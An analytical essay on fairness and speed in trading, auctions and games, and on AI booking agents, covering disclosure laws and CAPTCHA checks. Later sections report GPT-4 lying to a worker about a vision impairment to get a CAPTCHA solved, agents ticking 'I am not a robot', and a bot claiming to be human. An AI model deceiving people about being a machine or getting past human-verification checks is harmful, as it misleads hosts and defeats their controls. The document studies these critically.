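Many trades on a stock exchange involve a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell the same share and earns the small difference between the two prices. Angel and McCabe (2010), in *Fairness in Financial Markets*, compare this to a used-car dealer's business. In their example, an investor will pay at most $10.00 for a share and its owner wants at least $10.10, so they don't trade. A market maker then offers to buy at $10.04 and sell at $10.06. The next seller gets $10.04 instead of $10.00, the next buyer pays $10.06 instead of $10.10, and the market maker keeps two cents.

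These offers stay open until somebody accepts them or the market maker cancels them, which is dangerous when prices move. Suppose the same share also trades on another exchange:

1. A large purchase on the other exchange pushes the price there up to $10.20.
2. All the fast traders see this at practically the same moment. The market maker sends a message cancelling the old offer to sell at $10.06, while other traders send messages accepting it.
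3. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If an acceptance arrives before the cancellation, its sender gets a share worth about $10.20 for $10.06, and the market maker loses 14 cents.

Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. Nobody has lied or used secret information. Even if every trader had identical equipment, the exchange would still have to process one order first, and the trader who sent it would get the 14 cents.

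Competition between traders has mainly made the races faster, without reducing the typical profit from each one. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied price gaps between two investments that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but the typical profit from each gap stayed about the same. They estimated that this one kind of trade was worth around $75 million a year, which helps to explain why firms pay for microwave links and for space on the roofs of exchanges.

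For a long time nobody could measure sniping across a whole market, because ordinary exchange data leave out the messages that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used London Stock Exchange records of every message, including the late ones, about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. For each of the 100 largest companies, there were an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and these races accounted for about 22% of the trading in those companies' shares. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

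Luck also matters at that speed. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange slightly before the winner's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed their order. Still, the same six firms won 82% of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2. But market makers who expect to lose races protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about 53p for every £10,000 traded outside the races. Investors were paying a little over £3 per £10,000 to trade, so ending the races would cut that cost by 17%. Applied to stock markets worldwide, their results suggest about $5 billion a year is at stake, though this extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. They think the cost is too small for ordinary households saving for retirement to worry about.

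### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all together at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time.

This would help the market maker in two ways. If the news arrives early in the tenth of a second, the market maker has plenty of time to cancel the old offer. If the market maker still fails to cancel, all the snipers' orders go into the same batch, so the snipers have to outbid each other for the share. That pushes the price the market maker receives up from $10.06 towards $10.20. Being 10 millionths of a second faster than a rival would matter only if the news came at just the wrong moment near the end of a batch, about once in 10,000 times.

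The proposal would stop tiny differences in speed from deciding who gets the money, without banning computers or making anyone slow down. Ordinary investors would wait up to a tenth of a second longer for their trades, which very few of them would notice.

### When a faster trader helps other people

Some of the speed on exchanges is useful. A market maker who can cancel quickly can offer better prices, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human traders to computers has on the whole made trading cheaper. Fast traders also correct prices. Angel and McCabe describe a fund that sells for $100.00 when the shares it holds cost only $99.90. Traders who buy the shares and sell the fund push the two prices together, so people who invest in the fund don't overpay.

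But the public benefit depends on how much sooner the correction comes than it otherwise would have. If one trader corrects a price 10 millionths of a second before the next one would have, that trader gets the whole profit, while other people get the correct price only that much sooner, which is worth practically nothing to them. Replacing a clerk who took ten minutes with a computer that takes a second creates value, but beating another computer by millionths of a second mostly moves the profit from one firm to another.

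Angel and McCabe conclude that speed itself is neither fair nor unfair, and that fairness depends on how traders use it. The same rules apply to everyone, and any firm can pay a published price to put its computers in the exchange's data centre. They point out that markets have always been unequal, since some investors can hire better analysts, and Warren Buffett has more skill than most. They say a few millionths of a second matter only to high-frequency traders competing with each other.

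The later London figures make that last claim doubtful. The six leading firms made about 80% of the successful trades in races, but other traders had posted 58% of the offers taken in those races. Much of the money therefore went from other traders to a few of the fastest. Investors who never entered a race also paid, through wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Equal rules don't remove that cost, but they make it hard to say that a winning firm cheated anyone.

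### Orders that traders don't mean

Angel and McCabe do condemn spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and intends to cancel them before anyone accepts. In their example, an investor wants 5,000 shares that are on sale at $10.02. The investor places false orders to sell at $10.01, and other sellers' programs lower their prices to match. The investor then cancels the false orders and buys at $10.01, saving $50. Spoofing is illegal in the United States, and in 2010 the industry's regulator fined the brokerage firm Trillium for it.

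A spoofer has to be fast, because someone might accept a fake offer to sell before the spoofer cancels it. But the objection to spoofing is that it is deceptive, which would still be true if someone managed to do it slowly. A sniper's orders are genuine, so a ban on deception does not stop sniping.

Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, think that even spoofing should be allowed. They compare it to bluffing in poker, since the spoofer risks having the order accepted by anyone quick enough. Large investors also hide their intentions, by splitting big orders into small ones, and nobody calls that misconduct. They also argue that successful spoofing drives out badly designed trading programs, making the market more reliable.

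One could defend burglary in the same way, since it encourages people to buy better locks. Cooper and colleagues raise this objection and reply that competition between trading programs benefits society overall, but they admit there isn't enough evidence to be sure. Their comparison with split orders is also weak. An investor who sells 100 shares and keeps quiet about another 9,900 wants to sell the 100, while a spoofer doesn't want to sell any of the shares he offers.

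They define cheating as breaking the rules of a fair practice, and say that bluffing is fine in poker because the rules allow it. But the rules of the stock market forbid spoofing. They have at most given a reason to change those rules, and until the rules change, spoofing is cheating by their own definition.

Even Cooper and colleagues would prohibit quote stuffing, in which a trader sends and cancels thousands of orders a second to clog the exchange so that competitors can't get through. An agent that requested a booking page so often that the page stopped loading for other people would do similar harm, even if its principal didn't intend it. It is hard to describe winning by slowing everyone else down as competence.

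### Bidding in the last seconds

Sniping, or bidding just before an online auction closes, has little to do with quick reactions. On eBay, a bidder enters the most they are willing to pay, and the site bids for them, only as high as needed to keep them in the lead. Suppose Dina would pay $100 for a lamp but enters $40, planning to raise it if anyone outbids her. Erik would pay only $70, and he enters that five seconds before the auction closes. The price rises to just over $40 and Erik wins, because Dina has no time to raise her bid.

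The lamp went to the person who wanted it less. If Dina had entered $100 at the start, she would have won and paid just over $70, about $30 more than the seller received.

Amazon used to run similar auctions, but a bid in the last ten minutes kept the auction open until ten minutes had passed without another. Under that rule, Dina could have answered Erik. Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 240 auctions on each site from late 1999 and early 2000. They found bids in the last minute of 89 eBay auctions and one Amazon auction. For auctions that Amazon extended, they counted back from when each would have closed without the late bid. More experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay, and there were weaker signs that they bid earlier on Amazon, so bidders had probably learned which timing worked better on each site.

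The two sites may also have attracted different people. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, removed this problem by assigning people to the different rules at random in a laboratory. Under every rule, about 40% of bidders bid late in their first auction. By the eighteenth, about 10% did so when a late bid extended the auction, 80% when the ending was fixed, and 50% when the ending was fixed and each late bid had a one-in-five chance of getting lost. Under the extension rule, the item also went slightly more often to the person who valued it more, and sellers earned slightly more. The researchers warn that these last two results may not carry over to real auction sites.

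eBay refused to hear complaints about sniping. It conceded that losing in the last minutes "may feel unfair", but told bidders that they could avoid this by entering their true maximum early. For someone like Dina, this is a good answer. She could have protected herself without being fast or even being awake at the end.

It is less helpful to an expert on antiques, because other bidders can infer from the expert's early bid that a piece is valuable. Some of the snipers whom Roth and Ockenfels surveyed said they bid late for this reason. Sniping may do some good here if it gives people a better reason to become experts. But someone who bids late only to stop Dina from answering doesn't provide that benefit.

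More than 90% of the snipers who answered the survey had never used sniping software, though many set their computer's clock to eBay's time. Most had missed at least one auction because their bid arrived too late. Software made sniping more convenient, but the advantage came from the auction's fixed end time. Amazon removed most of that advantage without having to find out who was using software.

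### AlphaStar's clicks

In StarCraft II, a computer game, players build armies and fight each other in real time. According to Scientific American, professionals make more than 300 actions a minute. In December 2018, an AI program called AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, one of the best professionals, by five games to nil. DeepMind (2019), which built the program, announced the result the following month as the first time an AI had beaten a top professional.

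Critics soon asked whether AlphaStar had better strategies or just clicked faster. One of them, Aleksi Pietikäinen, argued that it had played with superhuman speed and precision, according to Boing Boing. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarizes his article and gives rates of more than 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds at a time, and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. At 1,000 a minute, AlphaStar would make about 83 actions in five seconds, while a professional at 300 a minute would make 25. A limit on the average rate over a whole game would not prevent such five-second bursts, which can be long enough to decide a battle.

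Pietikäinen also guessed that the cause lay in AlphaStar's training, which was based partly on records of people's games. People often click when they don't need to. If AlphaStar had picked up this habit, DeepMind might have had to let it click faster, and it could then have used the extra clicks in battle. Days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note to one of its graphs acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either professional it had played.

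By October 2019 the developers had slowed AlphaStar to at most 22 actions in any five seconds, although one of these could count as up to three on the game's own counter. It also had to move its view around the map, as a person does. The developers reasoned that the game's designers had people's physical limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the game. The slower version still ranked above 99.8% of active players, which is much better evidence of skill than the first matches were.

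It didn't make the contest equal in every way. A commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that a program still selects and clicks with perfect precision, while a person has to use a mouse. If the developers gave it a virtual mouse, someone could complain that human eyes can't take in the whole screen at once. The commenter thought this made the debate about fairness rather misguided. But a contest only needs to remove the differences that would stop it from testing what its organisers and spectators care about, and many people who watch StarCraft care more about strategy than about clicking.

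### A class place released at 7 a.m.

People in these three fields tend to defend speed when it benefits others and to attack it when it only changes who gets a fixed prize. A market maker who updates prices quickly makes trading cheaper, but a sniper who wins by 5 millionths of a second does almost nothing for anyone else. This distinction applies less well to games, where the prize is nearly always fixed. People accept that speed decides a sprint because a sprint is meant to test speed.

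Suppose a gym releases ten places in a popular class at 7 a.m. Members clicking by hand would fill it in about a minute, and their AI agents would fill it in under a second. The class fills either way, so the extra speed only changes who gets in. The same is true of restaurant tables released at noon.

Having an agent request a place at the gym benefits its principal, who can stay in bed, but this would be just as true if the agent took thirty seconds to make the request. The agent needs to be fast only because others want the same place, and the gym probably doesn't want to test how quickly people can make a request.

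Speed can create value later, when an agent takes a late cancellation that would otherwise have left a place empty. But if five members' agents are all watching for cancellations, any of them would fill the place, so being half a second faster than the others adds no value.

By this test, most of an agent's advantage at 7 a.m. is speed that only moves a place from one member to another. That doesn't make the principal a cheat, since a lottery for a fixed number of places also only decides who gets them, and lotteries can be fair.

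Slower members are worse off than Dina was, because they cannot protect themselves by entering a maximum bid the night before. Giving them ten more minutes to answer wouldn't help, since the price of the class is fixed and they cannot offer more. The gym could treat all requests made before 7.15 as if they had arrived together, as a batch auction would, but it would then need some way other than price to choose among them. That change would take away the advantage of a member with a very fast agent, but the member would have little ground for complaint.

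## Whether an agent must say that it is not a person

Some restaurants in London have gone back to taking bookings by telephone because of AI agents. But an agent can telephone too, and whoever answers may mistake it for a human diner. People who object only to dishonest methods then have to decide whether it is dishonest for the agent not to say that it is an AI.

### Silence, denial and invented lives

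Debates about this often run together four acts:

- staying silent about being a machine, when the other person hasn't thought about it
- letting someone go on believing that they are dealing with a person
- denying being a machine when asked
- inventing a human life story

Suppose Fay is selling a bicycle for $80, and an agent writes to ask whether she would take $65. She doesn't wonder who is writing. The agent gains little by not saying that it isn't a person, although Fay might hold out for more if she knew that it was asking fifty other sellers at the same time.

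Fay then replies that she is tired of bots and will accept $65 from someone who has bothered to write in person. If the agent agrees, it gets a discount that she meant for people. In *Smith v Hughes*, the farmer didn't have to correct the trainer's belief that the oats were old. But the agent knows that Fay's offer has a condition it doesn't meet. A person who writes to her an hour later has lost the chance to buy the bicycle at that price.

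Denying being a machine matters most on the telephone. A restaurant manager who hangs up on machines may ask whether the caller is real. An agent that lies can stay on the line and ask for a table, which an honest agent can't do, and the next human caller may find the table gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a test in which WIRED easily got a customer-service bot from Bland AI to claim to be human during a mock call from a dermatology office.

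The committee's example of an invented life is Liv, a Facebook bot that Meta presented as a Black queer mother of two. Liv wasn't competing for anything, but an agent could tell Fay that its daughter needs the bicycle to get to school. Whether such a sentence is a lie depends partly on whose life it describes. Secretaries have long written "I" in letters for their employers to sign. If an agent applies for a job in a nanny's name and mentions "my six years with one family", the employer will take this to be about the nanny, so the claim is honest if she spent six years there.

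### Google Duplex

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recorded phone call at the company's developer conference. A system called Duplex had called a hair salon and used a woman's voice to book a haircut for a client. It said "mm-hmm" when the receptionist asked it to wait. It didn't say it was a machine, and the receptionist gave no sign of suspecting it.

Duplex did not lie in that call, but its hesitations and murmurs made the receptionist more likely to mistake it for a person. Critics objected at once, and within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product. When the company showed Duplex to reporters that June, the calls began with a statement that they came from Google's automated booking service.

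### Which laws require disclosure

A disclosure duty is a legal or moral duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Lawmakers wrote disclosure laws mostly with businesses' chatbots in mind, so these laws often don't cover an agent that acts for a buyer.

| Law | In force from | Agent acting for a business | Agent acting for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Online, if used to deceive | Online, if used to deceive |
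| Utah | May 2024 | Mainly when a consumer asks | No |
| Maine | September 2025 | If a reasonable consumer may be misled | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious |
| California's AB 1609 | January 2027 | Large businesses' customer service | No |

California passed its bot law in the same year as the Duplex demonstration. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only when whoever uses it also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

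These conditions exclude many cases. An agent that calls itself Anna and sincerely offers Fay $65 has misled her about what it is, but not about the offer, so its principal has probably done nothing illegal. Inventing the daughter is closer to what the law prohibits, because the agent is then deceiving Fay about the content of the message to get her to sell. The law covers buyers, since it mentions purchases as well as sales.

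The definitions in California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* narrow the law further. A bot is an automated account on which "all or substantially all" of the activity comes from something other than a person, so an agent that shares its principal's ordinary account may not count as one. "Online" means public websites and apps, so the law would not have applied to an ordinary telephone call like the one Duplex made.

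AB 410, a bill to amend this law, would have covered all four acts. In its original form, it required bots to identify themselves before any interaction, to answer truthfully when asked and not to mislead people about what they are. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a committee held the bill back in August 2025. California passed a narrower law, AB 1609, in September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*, from January businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer-service chatbot as human, on the telephone or online. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for later ones. The new law does not apply to a diner's agent, because the agent does not provide customer service.

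Maine's law, unlike California's bot law, doesn't require proof of an intent to deceive. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) require a clear notice whenever someone uses a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer in a way that may make a reasonable consumer think it is human. But a restaurant that takes a booking is not a consumer, so a diner's agent probably doesn't have to notify it. Utah's law, amended in 2025, also concerns suppliers dealing with consumers. A supplier generally has to disclose its AI only when the consumer clearly asks, though members of licensed professions must disclose it unasked in some high-risk conversations.

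The EU imposes a much wider duty. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The EU postponed several other parts of the Act in the summer of 2026, but *You talkin' to me?*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that it did not postpone Article 50(1). The duty has applied since 2 August, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

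The Act doesn't mention agents, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Under them, such an agent must disclose by the first contact that it is AI and whom it is acting for. It must also identify itself as AI if someone asks or seems confused. Calling itself an "assistant" is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

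On this reading, an agent that telephones a restaurant in Paris for a diner has to identify itself. The duty falls on the company that provides the agent, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of users, so a diner who stopped the agent from identifying itself would probably not break Article 50. An agent that only fills in a web form probably has no duty under this paragraph either, because it is dealing with software. A job applicant who checks an AI-written letter and sends it herself doesn't have to mention the AI. The Act also doesn't protect restaurants in Britain, which has left the EU.

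### How people treat a machine once they know

In *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues measured how disclosure affects sales. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold about as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

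By those figures, a chatbot that disclosed it was not a person would have sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker, so its whole advantage over such workers depended on customers not knowing. The effect of disclosure may well be smaller now that so many people use AI, since customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly even then.

In the same year, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues studied cooperation rather than selling. Almost 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each played with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and lied to others. Bots that passed as people won more cooperation than people did. The bots lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with a bot, and those players stayed wary even after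 many rounds with a cooperative one.

Nobody in either experiment was relying on the bot to get something for them. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Fabian Dvorak and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of an agent's principal. Their 3,552 participants played two-player games for money. In some games ChatGPT made one player's decision, but that player still received the winnings. People who knew that ChatGPT was deciding were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative, even though a person bore the cost. When they knew only that ChatGPT might be deciding, the researchers found no such harm. Participants were also more willing to let ChatGPT decide for them when the other player would not find out.

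Disclosure can occasionally help an agent. In a small 2003 experiment by Alan Sanfey and colleagues, one player proposed how to split $10, and the other could accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. People rejected offers of $1 or $2 more often when they came from a person than from a computer, perhaps because a low offer from a computer is less insulting. An agent making a very low offer might therefore do better by disclosing that it is not a person. But the computer in that game was not bargaining for anyone, and Fay might be just as insulted by a low offer if she knew that a person had sent the agent.

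### When honesty costs the principal the table

People may refuse to deal with an agent that says it is not a person, or may offer its principal worse terms. But if the agent stays silent, they lose the chance to decide whether to deal with a machine.

Those who think an agent need not disclose that it is an AI can point out that nobody has to volunteer everything in a bargain. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company bought land in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names, because the owners would have asked for more if they had known who was buying. The same people can add that many refusals to deal with an AI are mere prejudice. In a study by Luo and colleagues, customers bought less from a chatbot when told what it was, although it had otherwise sold as well as skilled workers. A deaf diner whose agent phones a restaurant for her will not get a table if the manager hangs up at the word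 "AI".

The manager may have better reasons than prejudice. One restaurateur finds that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled or wrong, and a call from an agent takes up the manager's time but hardly any of the diner's. Failing to say that a caller is an AI also differs from keeping a budget private, because everyone who haggles knows that the other side has a limit it isn't revealing, while many people who answer a telephone still assume that a human voice belongs to a human.

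As agents become common, fewer people will assume that a caller is human, so an agent that doesn't say what it is will deceive fewer people. But human callers will be worse off, because a manager who can no longer tell them from agents will start to suspect them too.

Pattison and colleagues argue that agents should state their purpose and whom they act for, and that online platforms should in return disclose how they treat agents, which they now often block or slow down in secret. They also argue that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the mildest means that work. This is a fair exchange for large platforms, since an agent has little reason to identify itself to a site that will secretly give it worse service. Requiring the owner of a twelve-seat restaurant to justify hanging up on an agent is harder to defend.

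None of the arguments for letting an agent stay silent about not being a person justifies a denial. A manager who asks whether the caller is a person has shown that the answer matters, and a principal who fears a refusal can have the agent end the call and then call back personally. Inventing a life story is even worse if it wins sympathy that the principal's real circumstances would not.

Utah generally requires an agent to say that it is not a person only when someone asks. This works poorly on the telephone, because a busy manager would have to ask every caller, and some human callers would take offence. An agent can disclose what it is in an opening sentence that takes a few seconds. Luo and colleagues found that later disclosure reduced sales less, but by then the customer has already spent time on a conversation they might not have wanted.

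The EU's requirement to name the principal could make some refusals less likely. A manager who would hang up on an anonymous machine might listen to an agent calling for a regular guest or for someone who is deaf. But a deaf diner may not want to tell a restaurant that she is deaf just to get a table.

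## Whether an agent may pass a check meant to admit only people

Website owners use human-verification checks, which are tests meant to let people through and keep automated programs out. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026) traces the name to a 2003 paper from Carnegie Mellon University. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, which computers of the time read badly. When software became able to read them, designers switched to photographs of traffic lights and crosswalks, but software later became able to recognise those too.

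According to Telegraph India's *Websites no longer trust visitors*, many checks now use mouse movements, typing speed and device details to estimate whether a visitor is a person, and show a puzzle only when the result is unclear.

A host may use a check to keep all software off the site, or only to make bulk requests time-consuming. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic, a task that takes a person little effort and a program a lot. Suppose a puzzle takes ten seconds. Someone who wants two concert tickets will hardly notice, but a broker who sends 10,000 requests needs nearly 28 hours of somebody's time. An AI agent that solves one puzzle for one diner completely defeats a check meant to keep out all software. It does little harm to a check meant to limit bulk requests, since that check was never supposed to stop a single request.

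### Lies, locks and stand-ins

In a 2023 test, GPT-4 asked a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 told this lie to the worker, not to the website.

By July 2025 an AI agent could click a "verify you are human" checkbox. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT agent casually brushes aside ‘I am not a robot’ captcha* describes screenshots in which OpenAI's agent, while filling in a web form, wrote that it would click one.

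An agent that ticks the box makes a false statement, because the checkbox concerns whoever is operating the page. One defence is that the agent was speaking for its human user, as it does when it writes a job application in a nanny's name. But a person runs every ticket bot too, so the answer would be useless to the host if it meant only that a person was involved somewhere.

Solving a puzzle is less clearly deceptive, since the agent asserts nothing in words. But it still gives the host a false belief, and an agent that knows what the puzzle is for is much like the agent that took Fay's discount for human buyers. With an invisible check, the agent may not know it is being tested. It then deceives nobody by filling in a form in its usual way, but it does deceive the host if it imitates a person's hesitations to get through.

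Passing a check could also count as circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that enforces a posted rule. An agent that gives the right answer hasn't broken anything, but neither has someone who guesses a password to get in where they aren't wanted. Pattison and colleagues note that American platforms can invoke the anti-hacking law when someone circumvents their technical controls. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity depended on who enters Amazon's computers, so it doesn't settle how the law treats a shopper's agent that solves a puzzle to get in.

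Pattison and colleagues also give the best argument that an agent acting for a real customer does nothing wrong. They argue that if a person may use a service, they should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. They accept that a host may refuse human stand-ins, because a stand-in might get for free something they would otherwise have paid for. That reason doesn't apply to an agent, which has no use for the service itself and would never have been a customer.

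This argument, like the comparison with ad blocking, is weaker when an agent books a restaurant's last table, because another diner loses out. It also doesn't support an agent that gets in by passing as a person, since Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves.

### How well agents do on common checks

In May 2025, these checks still stopped most agents. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 kinds of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles on average, and every agent did far worse. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to run and solved only 5%.

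A year later, the best agents had nearly caught up on simple versions of these checks. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of check that required them to click, drag and type on a page as a visitor would. The table shows the share of checks that the three strongest models passed.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page (ten kinds) | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
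| Page cluttered with distractions (ten kinds) | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder versions (five kinds) | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Solving process also checked (eight kinds) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

In the last row, a right answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags matched the way the puzzle is supposed to be solved. Without that condition, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 88% of the same eight kinds of puzzle. At least for these models, then, checking how a visitor works still distinguished agents from people much better than checking the answer did.

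All three models have since had successors, and the evidence about those conflicts. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful models trying to pick the odd shape out of a set. It went over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired. Schneier had also read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game made of mock CAPTCHAs. (A reader of the blog who had worked for years in biology was stuck on level 4, which asks for vegetables.)

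A check can remove an agent's speed advantage even when it cannot keep the agent out. An agent that takes minutes to solve a puzzle may eventually get in, but it will not get a table that people book within 90 seconds of noon. The effect may not last, since software now passes checks faster than people do, according to Rijo's explainer.

Invisible checks also vary in how many bots they catch. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five of them on 150 automated sessions each, a third of which used AI agents. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of them. Roundtable sells the top-scoring system, and it didn't measure how often each system mistakes a person for a bot. Without that figure a high score means little, because a system that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of bots.

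### What developers tell their agents to do

Many of the agents in Roundtable's test refused to attempt a puzzle because of the developer's rules, although most solved it easily when they tried.

Anthropic has the strictest published rule among the main developers. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits Claude from bypassing CAPTCHAs in a user's browser, and its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists "bypassing bot authorizations" among the actions Claude cannot take. Users remain responsible for obeying any limits websites place on automated access.

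OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent that ticked the box in 2025 (*ChatGPT agent*). The company's newer cloud browser may stop at a CAPTCHA and can hand the page back to the user (*Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*).

Google leaves more of this decision to the companies that build agents on its Gemini models. Its guide for them, *Computer use*, includes a sample instruction that an agent must never try to solve a CAPTCHA, "even if you are capable". The same instruction then tells the agent to ask the user to confirm before doing so. This could mean that the user has to solve the puzzle, or that the agent may solve it once the user agrees. Companies can also leave the sample instruction out.

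These rules cover particular products, not everything the underlying models do. The Claude model that ran out of time was evidently trying to pass a check, and the agent that found the fault in the Melbourne gym's software was Claude running inside another company's program. A diner whose agent stops at a check can therefore lose a table to a diner whose agent tries to pass it, which gives people a reason to choose the second kind of agent.

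Handing the puzzle to the user is a reasonable compromise when the host wants to limit requests by making each one take effort, since a person again has to be there and spend ten seconds on it. The nurse on her ward would have to pick up her phone. If the host wants no software at all, handing over the puzzle doesn't help, because the check then shows only that a person was present for one step, while a program did the rest of the booking.

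### Identifying the agent or the person behind it

Some companies and researchers would rather have visitors prove who they are than have hosts guess who is human. Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare supports, does this for agents with digital signatures:

1. The agent's developer creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. The developer's system signs each request that the agent sends, using the secret key.
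3. The website fetches the published key and uses it to verify the signature.

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* shows such an arrangement and links to OpenAI's published keys. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, whereas any browser can copy the label another browser uses to identify itself, as Perplexity's Comet copied Chrome's. @IT reports that Browserbase, which works with Cloudflare on the scheme, expects website owners to care less about whether a visitor is human and more about whether they can trust it.

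A signature proves to the host which developer's system sent a request, but not whether the agent works for one diner or for a reseller with 500 accounts. It also doesn't reveal agents that don't sign, and Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems count only bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern. Honest agents then become the easiest to block, which discourages developers from signing. Hosts could also shut out new developers if they accept signatures from only a few well-known ones.

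To limit how much one person takes, a host needs to know whom an agent acts for. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that counting agents is no substitute, because one operator can copy an agent at almost no cost and make the copies look independent. Pattison and colleagues point to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) for a way to extend existing login systems so that an agent carries a verifiable link to its principal. A restaurant could then see that two agents asking for Friday's tables work for the same man, and could hold him responsible if he keeps neither booking.

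Someone has to vouch for the link between an agent and its principal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares this to a bank checking a state register before lending to a company, and says that the equivalent infrastructure for agents does not exist yet. Privacy is also a problem. A person can browse a restaurant's website without giving a name, but an agent that always names its principal would let the restaurant record everything the principal considered. Pattison and colleagues suggest that, where people may browse anonymously, an agent could prove that someone has authorised it without revealing who. But a restaurant cannot limit each principal to one table if it cannot tell anonymous principals apart.

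Personhood credentials are an attempt to solve this problem. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) defines them as digital credentials that let people show online services that they are real without disclosing any personal information. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. That person can then prove to a website that they hold one. In the original proposal, from 2024, each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person, so a restaurant could refuse a second table to the same pseudonym but could not find out where else that person eats.

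Requiring the credential would mainly stop one person from posing as hundreds. It proves to the host that a distinct person exists, but not that the person is at the keyboard. Its holder can presumably let an agent use it, so people still wouldn't have to make the effort of asking at noon themselves.

A broker could still pay people to lend their credentials. Someone who doesn't want to eat at the steakhouse loses nothing by renting out a chance to book there, unless the restaurant also checks the credential at the door. Other people might not be able to get a credential because they lack identity papers or a suitable phone, or might refuse to let an issuer scan their face. They would be shut out of every website that requires a credential, which would be far worse than failing a puzzle or being shut out of one restaurant.

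### Whether a check still counts when it doesn't work

Until such schemes are common, hosts will keep using checks, and some people think an agent may ignore them because they no longer show whether a visitor is human. Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 agents visit a booking page. If people pass 93.3% of the time and agents pass 90%, the check turns away 67 people and 100 agents, and agents still make up 49% of the visitors who get through. If agents pass only 45% of the time, their share falls to about a third. These rates come from different sets of puzzles, and people would probably also do worse on puzzles hard enough to stop most agents. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) notes that some tasks are now easy for AI but take people too long, so making puzzles harder will eventually keep out people instead of agents.

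Even a test that only people could pass would not keep out a determined reseller, who can use a service that pays people small sums to solve the puzzles. The puzzles also take up ordinary customers' time, and a blind customer may be unable to solve a picture puzzle at all. GPT-4's excuse of poor eyesight was believable because these checks do cause trouble for people who can't see well.

hCaptcha (2026), which sells checks, replies that they still raise attackers' costs and slow them down. The company has an obvious interest, but the argument is sound for resellers, who pay the extra cost thousands of times over. It gives a host little help against a thousand diners with one agent each.

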